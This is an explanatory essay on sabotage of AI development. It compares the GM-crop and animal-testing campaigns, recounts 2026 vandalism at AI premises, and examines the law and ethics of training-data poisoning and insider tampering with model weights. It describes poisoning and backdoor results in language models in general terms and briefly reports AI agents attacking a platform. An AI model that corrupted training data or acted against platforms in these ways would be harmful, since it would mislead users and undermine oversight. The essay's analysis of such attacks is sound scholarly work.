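The opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe came closest to getting what they wanted. From the late 1990s, activists in Britain, France, Germany and elsewhere pulled up or cut down trial crops, sometimes in daylight and in front of journalists. *Destruction of public and governmental experiments of GMO in Europe* (Kuntz, 2012) lists about 80 attacks on trials run by universities and public institutes alone. Today European farmers grow hardly any GM crops, while GM varieties account for most of the maize, soya and cotton grown in the United States.

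But the sabotage was only one of several pressures on GM crops. Public confidence in food safety had collapsed after the British government admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" could probably infect people. Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1998 and 1999. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 it has let each country ban their cultivation.

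In a 2003 survey for the European Commission, Lheureux and colleagues found that 39 per cent of responding companies and institutes had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. The developers mainly blamed unclear legal requirements and an uncertain market. Sabotage may have contributed to both by keeping the subject in the news, but the survey suggests it was not the main direct cause.

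Activists who sabotaged GM crop trials could have deprived their own movement of some of its best evidence. Between 1999 and 2003 the British government tested GM crops on ordinary farms. Activists destroyed some of the fields, but enough survived for the scientists to report that growing GM beet and oilseed rape, with the weedkillers designed for them, was worse for wildlife than growing the conventional crops. Growing GM maize was better for wildlife than growing conventional maize.

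Sabotage made research much more expensive. Rothamsted Research, a public institute in England, spent about £732,000 on a trial of GM wheat that began in 2012, and more than £2.2 million on fences and other security for it. A large company can absorb such costs more easily than a public laboratory can.

The effect of sabotage on public opinion is equally hard to isolate. In 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage to a field of GM maize, which suggests ordinary people could sympathise with them. But most Europeans were already wary of GM food, and openly destroying a crop few people wanted was unlikely to lose the activists much support.

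### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, or SHAC, was a campaign to close Huntingdon, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. It began in 1999, two years after a television documentary showed Huntingdon's staff hitting dogs. The documentary had already cost the company customers and put its licence in doubt, so SHAC did not cause all of its later financial trouble.

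Activists pressured Huntingdon's banks, insurers, shareholders and suppliers, which had much less reason than the company itself to put up with it. Many activists protested lawfully. Others damaged property, sent threats or falsely accused people connected with the business of child abuse. In 2001 attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director with wooden clubs.

This was very effective for a time. Huntingdon's bank withdrew, followed by its insurer and its auditor, and in 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the company's listing at the last moment. Had ordinary commercial pressure been the only factor, the company might well have closed.

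The British government kept Huntingdon Life Sciences open when Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) tried to close it. The Bank of England provided banking services and a government department arranged insurance. Parliament created new offences in 2005 to protect companies that deal with animal laboratories, and in 2009 a court sentenced seven campaigners to between four and 11 years in prison. The company survived under other names and owners, and SHAC disbanded in 2014.

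The wider militant movement also met open opposition. In 2006 hundreds of people marched through Oxford in support of a new animal laboratory, when many scientists had been afraid to defend their work in public. The marchers were responding to threats and violence against people as well as to damage, so the march is only limited evidence of how the public would react to damage alone.

The case suggests that governments will do a great deal to protect an industry they value. Many governments now regard AI as important to their economies and armed forces, and they would probably respond similarly to an attack that seriously threatened a leading AI company.

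### What research says about radical tactics

The best-known comparison of tactics is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and mainly violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that far more people will join a march or a strike than an armed group, and that a large movement is more likely to persuade officials and soldiers to change sides.

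The result does not transfer easily to AI, because the campaigns were large national struggles against governments and most of the violence was far more serious than a broken window or a corrupted dataset. People may also turn to violence where peaceful protest is least likely to work, which would make violent campaigns look less effective than they are. Chenoweth later reported that both methods had become less successful since 2010, with nonviolent revolutions succeeding less than 34 per cent of the time and violent ones about 8 per cent. The argument about participation still seems relevant, because secret sabotage gives most potential supporters no way to take part.

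Radical groups may also affect support for moderate groups in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and about another group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. When the other group used tactics such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect. This seems to be because radical tactics made the moderate group look more reasonable by comparison.

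However, in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics, such as vandalising property or blocking roads. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because people may turn against the vandals and towards a calmer group with similar aims, provided they can tell the two apart. Critics of AI who work openly, by suing companies or proposing laws, might benefit from the contrast, or suffer if the public or the police treat all critics alike.

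The experiments measured what people felt shortly after reading a description, and real politics can go differently. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Democratic presidential candidates did 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points better in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He concluded that these protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election. Those protests included riots in which people died, so sabotage alone might damage a cause much less.

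Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of climate politics, argues in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) that the movements climate activists admire for being peaceful also relied on people who destroyed property or threatened worse. His examples include the British suffragettes, who broke windows and set fire to empty buildings, and the African National Congress, which turned to sabotage in its struggle against apartheid after peaceful protest had failed. Malm wants activists to damage equipment that burns fossil fuels, without hurting people, so that investors will consider such equipment too risky.

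Malm is right that histories of successful movements often leave out the destruction, and some funding data also support him. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate Black organisations rose as other groups became more radical. But donations do not measure political success, and a campaign that included sabotage may have succeeded for other reasons. The suffragettes stopped their attacks when war began in 1914, and Parliament gave some women the vote in 1918. By then a much larger lawful movement had been campaigning for decades, women had done essential war work, and politicians had to rewrite the voting rules anyway so that returning soldiers could vote. Historians still disagree about whether the arson hastened or delayed the vote.

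Most of Malm's examples also had a mass movement behind them. Sabotage by a few people without one looks more like CLODO's, which had almost no lasting effect.

### Attacks on AI premises

Opponents of AI have begun to damage buildings as well as data. Late on 15 September 2026, vandals smashed several windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed graffiti on its walls. Police suspected about ten people and arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby (The Canadian Press, *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested*, 2026). *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police later released her without conditions. It adds that one of the slogans at Mila was "burn the data centers" and that another AI company's building nearby was hit.

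The attack came the night before ALL IN, a large Canadian AI conference, and the timing helped it attract attention. Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* (2026) mentioned the conference in its headline. The conference still went ahead. Maari's *On vit dans une dystopie* (2026) reports that more than 6,500 people from the technology industry attended, and that a photojournalist alleged police officers had assaulted him at a separate street protest against AI that Wednesday.

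Mila was an odd target for anyone worried about the dangers of AI, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about them. The vandals may object to AI as a whole, or they may have chosen Mila because they could reach the building. Public crop researchers were similarly exposed, since a trial in an open field is easier to attack than a company's headquarters.

The other known attacks have had little effect on AI development either, and none seems to have delayed a model. They include Extinction Rebellion's acid attack on Microsoft's data-centre site and a protest in which people stormed an OpenAI lobbying office, which Futurism says led to arrests.

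Local opposition to data centres may be having more effect than sabotage. Wilkins reports that social opposition threatened about $130 billion of planned investment in American data centres by mid-August 2026. That is an estimate of money at risk, not of cancelled projects. But unlike vandals who break windows, residents can stop a particular data centre by objecting at public meetings, voting out councillors or challenging a building permit.

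It is also too early to know whether the vandalism will change public opinion, and its effect will be hard to separate from that of other events. Maari describes the vandalism as part of a growing movement. In the same period, an Anthropic researcher who predicted that AI would kill everyone by the end of the decade resigned, and some 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the Hugging Face platform. Either event could have frightened more people than the vandalism in Montreal did.

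### How training data differs from a loom or a field

A developer can copy training data, which makes it much easier to replace than the targets of earlier saboteurs. A knitter who smashed a frame left the owner with nothing to work on until someone repaired it. Activists who pulled up a trial crop could delay the scientists by a whole growing season. A developer can replace corrupted data with a clean copy, if it has one, though it may have to retrain the model.

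Copying can also spread the damage. A broken loom harmed one employer, but a poisoned web page or code file can enter the datasets of many developers, including some the poisoner has no quarrel with. Someone who publishes corrupted data on the open web has very little control over who trains on it, whereas the Luddites at Bulwell could choose which frames to break.

The other large difference is that sabotage of AI training may go unnoticed. Everyone could see a broken machine or a trampled field, which is partly why such attacks could force concessions. In February 1811, before the Luddites broke any frames, knitters at Arnold in Nottinghamshire removed small parts from their employers' frames and left them in local churches. They offered to return the parts if the employers would pay fairly and hire trained workers, so the employers knew what they had lost and how to get it back.

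A data poisoner cannot easily make such an offer. The developer may not know there is anything to bargain about unless she announces what she has done, but then it learns what to look for and can remove the poison. She also cannot take the poison back, because other people may have copied it. An insider who secretly interferes with training has much the same difficulty, and making a demand could also help the company identify him.

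Secrecy is less of a problem for someone who only wants to slow AI down and doesn't care about credit. But hidden damage cannot draw people into a movement or make moderate critics look reasonable by comparison, because the public doesn't know that anyone is protesting. Users who notice that a chatbot has become less reliable will probably blame the company for poor work.

Hidden damage is also a weak deterrent, because other potential targets don't see it. After 1830, a farmer considering a new threshing machine could see the damage to his neighbour's barn. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that stopped collecting text from the open web for fear of poisoned pages.

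## What does the law say about poisoning and insider sabotage?

An employee who deliberately damages a model during training is probably committing a crime in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. The law is much less clear about someone who publishes false material on their own website and waits for a crawler to collect it. Posting false material on someone else's platform usually breaks the platform's rules but may not be a crime. Legislators wrote the main statutes with hackers in mind, so lawyers dealing with poisoned training data have to draw analogies from cases about deleted files and mass e-mails.

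### The American offence of damaging a computer

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Most of its offences involve accessing a computer without permission, but one covers damage. For that offence, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly sent a program, information, code or a command, and so intentionally damaged a "protected" computer without authorisation. Courts treat practically any internet-connected computer as protected.

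Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if it caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and usually up to one year if it did not. Attempts are also crimes, so a saboteur could go to prison even if colleagues caught the corrupted file in time.

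Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, concluded that poisoning an AI system very likely counts as damage. They considered a customer who feeds false data to a service that learns from its users, and gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Internet trolls got Tay to make racist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

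Two years earlier, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues were more cautious in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018). They thought the offence could plausibly cover an attack like one researchers had tried on a medical dataset, which changed the doses for a tenth of the patients by 359 per cent. But they could not say when harmless inputs to an open-ended system like Tay become malicious, or how badly such a system must behave before it counts as damaged.

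"Impairment" also poses a timing problem because it suggests that something was sound beforehand. A model that learned from poisoned pages from the start never existed in a better form, unlike a computer that worked until a virus infected it. Prosecutors could answer that the poison impaired the developer's dataset, which did exist, but no court is known to have ruled on that argument.

### Tampering from inside a company

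The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court ruling, explains why the damage offence applies to insiders. Thomas managed IT operations at ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company. Upset that the company had fired a friend, he spent a weekend deleting more than 600 files, stopping backups and setting up a fault that would cut off remote access after he resigned. The company spent over $130,000 repairing the damage.

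Thomas argued that he could not have caused damage "without authorisation", because his job included deleting data and taking systems offline. The judges assumed that this routine work counted as damage, but held that the offence covers intentional damage when "there was no permission to engage in that particular act of damage", even if the employee was allowed to cause other damage. They upheld his conviction. His sentence was the four months he had already spent in custody, three years of supervised release, and $131,391.21 in restitution.

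This reasoning applies well to AI training. Engineers discard documents, change settings and stop runs every day, and their employer permits this in order to improve the model. An engineer who used the same access to ruin the model would be in Thomas's position. The access offences would be harder to apply, because the engineer was allowed into the system.

Intent would be harder to prove in AI research than it was in the ClickMotive case, where witnesses at Thomas's trial testified that his actions did not look like normal maintenance or a beginner's mistakes. Sensible experiments often make a model worse, so an engineer could claim that a harmful change was one of them. The intent requirement also protects honest staff, since an employee who damages a model by accident does not commit this offence.

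Acting for a cause is not a defence under the statute, which exempts only authorised law-enforcement and intelligence work. Security researchers have some protection in practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes a 2022 Justice Department policy under which prosecutors should decline to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not cover people who want a product to fail, and it does not stop a company from suing.

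### False material on one's own website

A website owner who publishes false material puts it on her own server. A court might find that she "caused a transmission" because her server sends the page, but it does so only when the developer's crawler requests it. It is also unclear what authorisation she needed. Unlike Thomas, who damaged his employer's machines, she never touches the developer's computers, and the developer decides to copy her page and train on it. An artist who posts a picture altered with Nightshade is in much the same position.

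Prosecutors could reply that a developer who collects web pages has not agreed to receive sabotage. *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union of North America* (reproduced by FindLaw), a 2011 decision by another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, offers some support. Pulte, a house builder, alleged that after it fired a worker, the union bombarded it with thousands of calls and e-mails, which stopped its staff from using their e-mail normally.

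The judges rejected Pulte's claim of unauthorised access, because anyone was free to call or e-mail the company. But they allowed its damage claim to go ahead, reasoning that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a working computer system or makes it harder to use. The union did not need to know exactly what its messages would do, as long as it meant to cause damage. The judges took its call to "fight back" as a sign that it did.

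Poison Fountain's stated wish to damage AI systems would be similar evidence of intent. However, the union sent its messages to Pulte, while a poisoned page stays on its website until a crawler downloads it. The judges also decided only that Pulte's allegations, if true, were enough for a lawsuit. They did not decide that the union had broken the law.

A prosecutor would then have to show that the page did some harm. It would be very difficult to prove that Poison Fountain's material had made a particular model worse, because so little of it is known to have reached Common Crawl. Charging the owner with an attempt would avoid this problem, but the problem of authorisation would remain.

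Free-speech law would also protect many website owners who publish nonsense. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected speech. The protection is weaker when speech is part of a crime, so a court would still have to decide whether poisoning is a crime.

A developer that complained about poisoned pages might also have to defend how it obtained them. The law firm Ropes & Gray's guide *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that scraping is not inherently illegal in the United States but can lead to claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and computer misuse. Winning such a claim would not automatically excuse a website owner who meant to cause damage.

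Neither of the two articles by Siva Kumar and his colleagues cites a prosecution or lawsuit over protest poisoning. In an April 2026 essay that Stuff republished, researchers at Monash University still described the legal status of poisoning by individuals as "less clear" than developers' duties. American legislators have been working on a different threat. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an October proposal about foreign competitors who copy a model's abilities by training on its answers.

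### False material on somebody else's platform

A person who edits Wikipedia, posts on Reddit or uploads code to GitHub sends information to someone else's computer. That makes the transmission easier to prove, but these sites exist to receive material from the public.

American courts once disagreed about whether breaking a site's terms could make a visit unauthorised. As Siva Kumar and colleagues explained in 2020, a poisoner might therefore have been liable for an access offence in Texas but not in California. In 2021 the Supreme Court took the narrower view in *Van Buren v. United States*. It ruled that an officer who searched a police database for an improper reason had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use it. The court left open whether contract terms can ever limit access, but a false post on an open forum is unlikely to be an access offence.

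The damage offence might still apply, because it does not depend on access. A deliberately false edit impairs the integrity of an encyclopaedia in the ordinary sense. But if that were enough, many vandals and jokers would be federal criminals, and courts would probably resist that result. Prosecutors would have a better case against someone who used software to flood thousands of sites with comments, which is closer to what Pulte alleged. They might also have a better case against a user who deliberately corrupted a chatbot through its feedback system, as in the 2020 analysis.

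Contract law is more straightforward. Platforms can delete false material, close the account and, if they have lost money, sue. The Monash researchers think that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service too. Those terms apply to people who use the company's products, but a website owner usually has no agreement with the developer whose crawler visits her site. Employees have contracts, and a Chinese court treated the ByteDance intern's interference as a breach of his.

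### Lawsuits and conspiracy

Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, normally within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. In most cases they must show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which can include the cost of investigating the damage and restoring the system. Repeating two and a half hours of training on 1,024 chips would cost $5,120 at the $2 per chip-hour that the Olmo 3 team assumed. But courts disagree about whether such costs count if nothing interrupted the company's service.

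State law offers other claims, including one for interfering with another person's property. Intel brought this claim against a former employee who had sent critical e-mails to thousands of its staff. In 2003 California's Supreme Court ruled against the company because the e-mails had not damaged or slowed its computers. Intel was really objecting to what the messages said. A developer would argue that poisoned text is different because it makes the model itself work less well, but the developer would need evidence of that.

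People who plan sabotage together may be guilty of conspiracy, which carries the same penalties under the U.S. Code as the offence itself. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the crime, so subscribing to r/poisonai or laughing at its posts is not enough. Someone who knowingly supplied an insider with corrupted files would be at much greater risk. For website owners, a conspiracy charge depends on the same unsettled question as before, because agreeing to do something lawful is not a conspiracy to commit this offence.

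### Britain, the European Union and China

The main offences elsewhere overlap with the American one but differ in ways that could matter for poisoning.

| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, damage offence | Sending information or code that damages a computer | Intent to damage | Usually 10 years for a first serious offence |
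| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Intent to impair a computer, program or data, or recklessness | 10 years |
| EU Directive 2013/40 | Seriously hindering a system, or damaging or altering data, without right | Intent | Set by each country, at least 2 years |
| China's Criminal Law, Article 286 | Interfering with a system, or deleting, altering or adding data, with serious consequences | Intent | 5 years, or more in especially serious cases |

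Britain's law is broader than America's in several respects. Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person can be guilty without intending harm if they know that an act is unauthorised and are reckless about whether it will make data unreliable. They need not have a particular computer or program in mind, so a poisoner could be guilty even if she did not know which developer would collect her text. The Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for such a crime. This could apply to the few developers who maintain the poisoning tools that others use.

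The act must still be unauthorised, and here too the website owner's position is uncertain. In 2006 the High Court considered the case of a teenager who had sent about five million e-mails to a former employer. The court held that a company that accepts e-mail does not consent to messages meant to disrupt its system. By analogy, a developer that collects web pages may not consent to pages meant to corrupt its model. But the teenager sent the e-mails to the company himself, and the court did not have to consider a company that collected the harmful material on its own initiative.

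The EU directive requires member countries to criminalise two relevant kinds of conduct, at least in cases that aren't minor. The first is seriously hindering a computer system, including by putting data into it. Making a model give slightly worse answers may not meet that standard. The second is damaging or altering data, which plainly covers an employee who corrupts a dataset or a model's weights. It less clearly covers someone who adds a false page to a collection and leaves the rest alone. Each country has its own version of these offences, so the answer may differ between France and Germany, for example.

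China's offence covers adding data as well as deleting and altering it, which makes it a closer match for poisoning. Under a 2011 judicial interpretation, a loss of 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) can count as a serious consequence. Chinese courts have also convicted people who corrupted a system's inputs without touching its software. In a case that the Supreme People's Court published as guidance in 2018, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked air samplers with cotton yarn so that a monitoring system recorded false pollution readings. However, they tampered with official equipment, which a website owner who poisons their own pages does not do.

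### What developers must do

The law also puts a few duties on developers. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure, to take measures to prevent and detect data poisoning where appropriate. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it until December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

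General models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude have been subject to different rules since 2 August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable ones to test them, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, about nine times what the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed for pretraining. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

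Article 55 does not mention poisoning. An employee who altered a model's weights would clearly be a cybersecurity problem. It is much less obvious that a developer breaches the article's cybersecurity duty by failing to notice false statements among trillions of words of web text, especially if the statements create no large-scale danger.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with insiders. It requires the largest frontier developers to have a catastrophic-risk plan that explains how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes by people inside or outside the company. They must also report certain incidents to the state. But tampering with weights has to be reported only if it leads to death or injury, so a company would not have to report sabotage that only made its model worse under this rule.

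### Lawful routes for an alarmed employee

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's safety rules. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

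These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers and all independent contractors. They also do not cover reports to journalists or outside safety groups. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. California's older whistleblower law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but it does not protect someone who believes that a lawful project is too dangerous.

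EU protection covers more people, including contractors, trainees and former staff. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and can report it within the company or to an authority. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. Workers can go to the press only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

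Here too, the report must concern a breach of the law, or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. Both laws protect people for passing on information, but not for acting on it. An engineer who reported a dangerous model to the authorities and then corrupted its weights might be protected for the report, but would still be liable for the damage.

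## Can sabotage of AI training be morally justified?

People in the United States who hid runaway slaves were right to break the law, so whether sabotage is legal does not settle whether it is moral. Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University defend some data poisoning in *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (Stuff, 2026), an essay first published in The Conversation. They compare it to Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a segregated bus in Alabama, which led to a 13-month boycott, and to sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in sugar bowls.

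They argue that if AI companies, with the state's approval, are damaging people's rights to privacy, copyright, secure work or education, then poisoning "may constitute ethical civil disobedience". They admit that people's excessive trust in AI systems is a serious difficulty, because a poisoned model could add to the harm the protesters object to.

Rosa Parks is a weak comparison for sabotaging AI training. She acted openly, broke the rule she was protesting against and faced the penalty herself. The people who then boycotted the buses withheld their fares, which is more like blocking a crawler than feeding it false text. Putting salt in the sugar is a much closer comparison, because it spoils a product and the victim is a guest who has done nothing wrong. But the guest tastes the salt at once, whereas someone who gets a false answer about a medicine may never find out.

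Tanner and her colleagues also cite the 250-document result as a sign that a small amount of poisoned data can compromise a model of any size. The backdoors in that experiment left the models' ordinary answers intact, so the essay probably overestimates what a small protest could achieve.

### Rawls's conditions

The essay quotes the American philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he defined it narrowly, as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. The protesters also show fidelity to law, meaning they respect the legal system as a whole and accept punishment for breaking part of it.

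Many poisoners would count as conscientious, because that requires a sincere and serious conviction but not selflessness. An illustrator, for example, can object to AI on principle and also hope to earn more without it. It is less clear whether people who post jokes about rabies qualify, though some philosophers have accepted playful online attacks by the hacker group Anonymous as civil disobedience.

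Poisoning also seems nonviolent, because it uses no physical force, but it can still do harm. The philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that a lawful strike by ambulance workers may hurt people more than a minor act of vandalism does. False medical text in training data could too.

Most poisoning fails the condition of publicity. Rawls expected protesters to act openly and even to warn the authorities beforehand. Critics reply that a warning lets the authorities prevent the protest, and a developer who knew about a poisoned page would exclude it. Some of these critics accept a secret act if the person takes responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did when he leaked documents about American surveillance. A poisoner could do this by signing a public statement that identified the corrupted pages. The developer could then repair the damage, so this would only suit a poisoner who wanted to make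 a point rather than cause lasting damage. Poison Fountain announces its campaign, but its members are anonymous and do not offer themselves for punishment.

Civil disobedience has to break a law, and it is unsettled whether website owners may lawfully publish false text on their own pages. If they may, their poisoning is not civil disobedience. They would still have to justify deceiving people, though not breaking the law.

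Rawls thought that protesters should target a serious, long-standing injustice, appeal to principles that most people share, and try lawful methods before breaking the law. He considered racial segregation a clear enough injustice, but not economic inequality, so he would probably have doubted that a campaign against job losses met his conditions. Ronald Dworkin, another American philosopher, rejected illegal protest against nuclear weapons because it depended on a judgement about policy. His objection would also apply to illegal protest by people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Robert Goodin answered that the line between justice and policy is arbitrary. That seems right here, since exposing people to a serious risk of death without their agreement is surely unjust, if the risk is real.

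### Delmas's defence of secret resistance

Candice Delmas (2018), in *A Duty to Resist*, argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to disobedience that does not meet such standards. She calls lawbreaking "uncivil" if it is covert, anonymous, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive, and thinks it can be justified, and sometimes even a duty, in a legitimate democracy. Her examples include leaks and attacks that overload a website, and she allows that resistance may target a private company. Northeastern University's summary of the book also includes sabotage.

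The comparison with people who help undocumented migrants is a good answer to anyone who condemns data poisoning merely because it is secret, since those people must hide what they do to be able to help. But their secrecy protects the person in danger, whereas a poisoner's secrecy hides a fault from the model's users. A closer comparison is tree-spiking, in which environmental activists drive metal spikes into trees to stop loggers from felling them. The tactic has injured people. Both methods leave a hidden hazard in a raw material, and the person it hurts is unlikely to be the company's owner.

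Delmas derives the duty to resist from several principles that other philosophers use to explain why people should obey the law. Of these, the Samaritan duty best fits fears about AI. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *A Duty to Resist*, this duty requires people to help others who are in evident danger of severe harm, if they can do so without excessive risk to themselves. An engineer who expects a future model to kill people is relying on a forecast that many well-informed colleagues reject, so the danger is less evident than it is to someone who sees a child drowning.

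The reviewer also asks who may start a struggle on other people's behalf, because it often harms the people it is meant to help. Artists who poison their own pictures act on their own complaint, but Poison Fountain claims to defend the human species, which includes many chatbot users who have not asked anyone to sabotage the tools they use.

### The case for sabotage, step by step

The best case for sabotage begins with grave harm. Suppose that continuing to train more powerful models carries a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone, a figure chosen only for illustration. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to 400 million expected deaths, and a few broken chatbots seem trivial beside it. Even a campaign that reduced the risk by one part in a million would save 400 lives on average:

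400,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 400.

But a campaign that raised the risk by one part in a million, perhaps by moving work to a less careful company, would cause 400 deaths. With stakes this large, campaigners need to know whether they are raising or lowering the risk, and nobody can currently tell them.

The next step in the argument is that lawful methods have failed. Protesters could always try one more petition, so Rawls suggested they need only show that the majority is immovable or apathetic. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), from a group that campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development, says that most people already want a pause and that governments have not acted on this. If so, the majority is neither immovable nor apathetic, and more organised pressure might still succeed. The movement is also young. PauseAI began in May 2023, and the first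 laws on frontier models have only recently come into force. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years will say there is no time to wait, so this step depends heavily on how soon the danger is likely to come.

The sabotage must also be proportionate. Its harm should be much smaller than the harm it prevents, and should fall mainly on those responsible. Andreas Malm's proposal to damage fossil-fuel equipment is easier to defend on this point than sabotaging AI training, which can lead a model to give its users false medical advice.

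Finally, the sabotage needs a real chance of success. Some philosophers would excuse a protest that was unlikely to succeed overall if it brought temporary relief, as when people delay logging by hugging trees. Poisoning has not been shown to bring even that, since a mass campaign is unlikely to make a frontier model noticeably worse. If there is too little poison to harm users, it will probably not slow the company either, and if there is enough to weaken the finished product, it will affect the people who rely on it. Poisoning could slow the company without harming users only if the developer found the damage before release and lost time repairing it.

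### Protecting one's own work

Artists can argue more simply, without relying on any forecast, that they are entitled to make their pictures useless for training because a developer has taken, or may take, them without permission. The media scholar T.J. Thomson calls data poisoning "an innovative solution" to a violation of artists' and users' moral rights, and compares it with make-up patterns that prevent surveillance systems from recognising a face.

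The make-up is a good comparison for Glaze, which is designed to protect one artist's style. Nightshade is more like the dye that banks hide among banknotes, which ruins the money if a robber takes it. Most people would think the robber has no right to complain. With Nightshade, however, a customer asks for one object and gets a picture of another, even though it was the developer who took the artist's work. That is usually a minor nuisance, so Nightshade still seems defensible, especially if the artist has tried to keep crawlers out and a developer has ignored her. If developers reliably respected such refusals, she would have much less reason to harm their models.

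Poison Fountain cannot use this argument, because its members supply faulty code for developers to take rather than protecting code they wrote for another purpose. To justify supplying it, they need the whole argument about grave harm.

### An insider's breach of trust

A website owner usually owes an AI company only what people owe one another in general. An engineer at the company has made promises to it, and colleagues rely on those promises whenever they use the engineer's work. The engineer also has options that an outsider lacks, such as refusing a task, warning a manager or resigning, so it is harder for the engineer to claim that sabotage is a last resort.

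Access can also strengthen an insider's case. An engineer may know that a company is hiding a dangerous fault, and may be able to stop one particular model without affecting anyone else's. Philosophers have defended public officials who break the rules of their office to serve its real purpose. An engineer who halted an unsafe training run and immediately told the company why would be doing something similar. An engineer who secretly corrupted the run and let colleagues keep trusting the results would be much harder to defend.

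The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat shows why resigning can be wiser than sabotage. When war broke out in 1939, he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he told colleagues that one might be possible. Within a few years he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb. Resigning let him act on his new judgement without forcing everyone else to live with the consequences if he was wrong again.

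### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to sabotage is that it harms people who did not choose how the model was trained. TechRadar warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". In the medical experiment by Alber and colleagues, poisoned models gave more harmful answers while still passing standard tests. Similarly, a programmer who accepts faulty code from a poisoned model may pass the fault on to thousands of customers. A poisoner can reply that developers chose to train on unchecked text and are responsible for what they sell. Developers do share the blame, but their failure to check the text does not excuse the poisoner.

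Poisoners might also say that visible mistakes would lead people to trust AI less. This could work for absurd mistakes, such as a false claim that a president died of rabies, but not for the plausible ones that Poison Fountain produces.

Saboteurs also cannot easily control who gets hurt. Someone who poisons web data can argue that it will affect only developers who scrape the web, but these include the universities and non-profit projects that are least able to filter it out.

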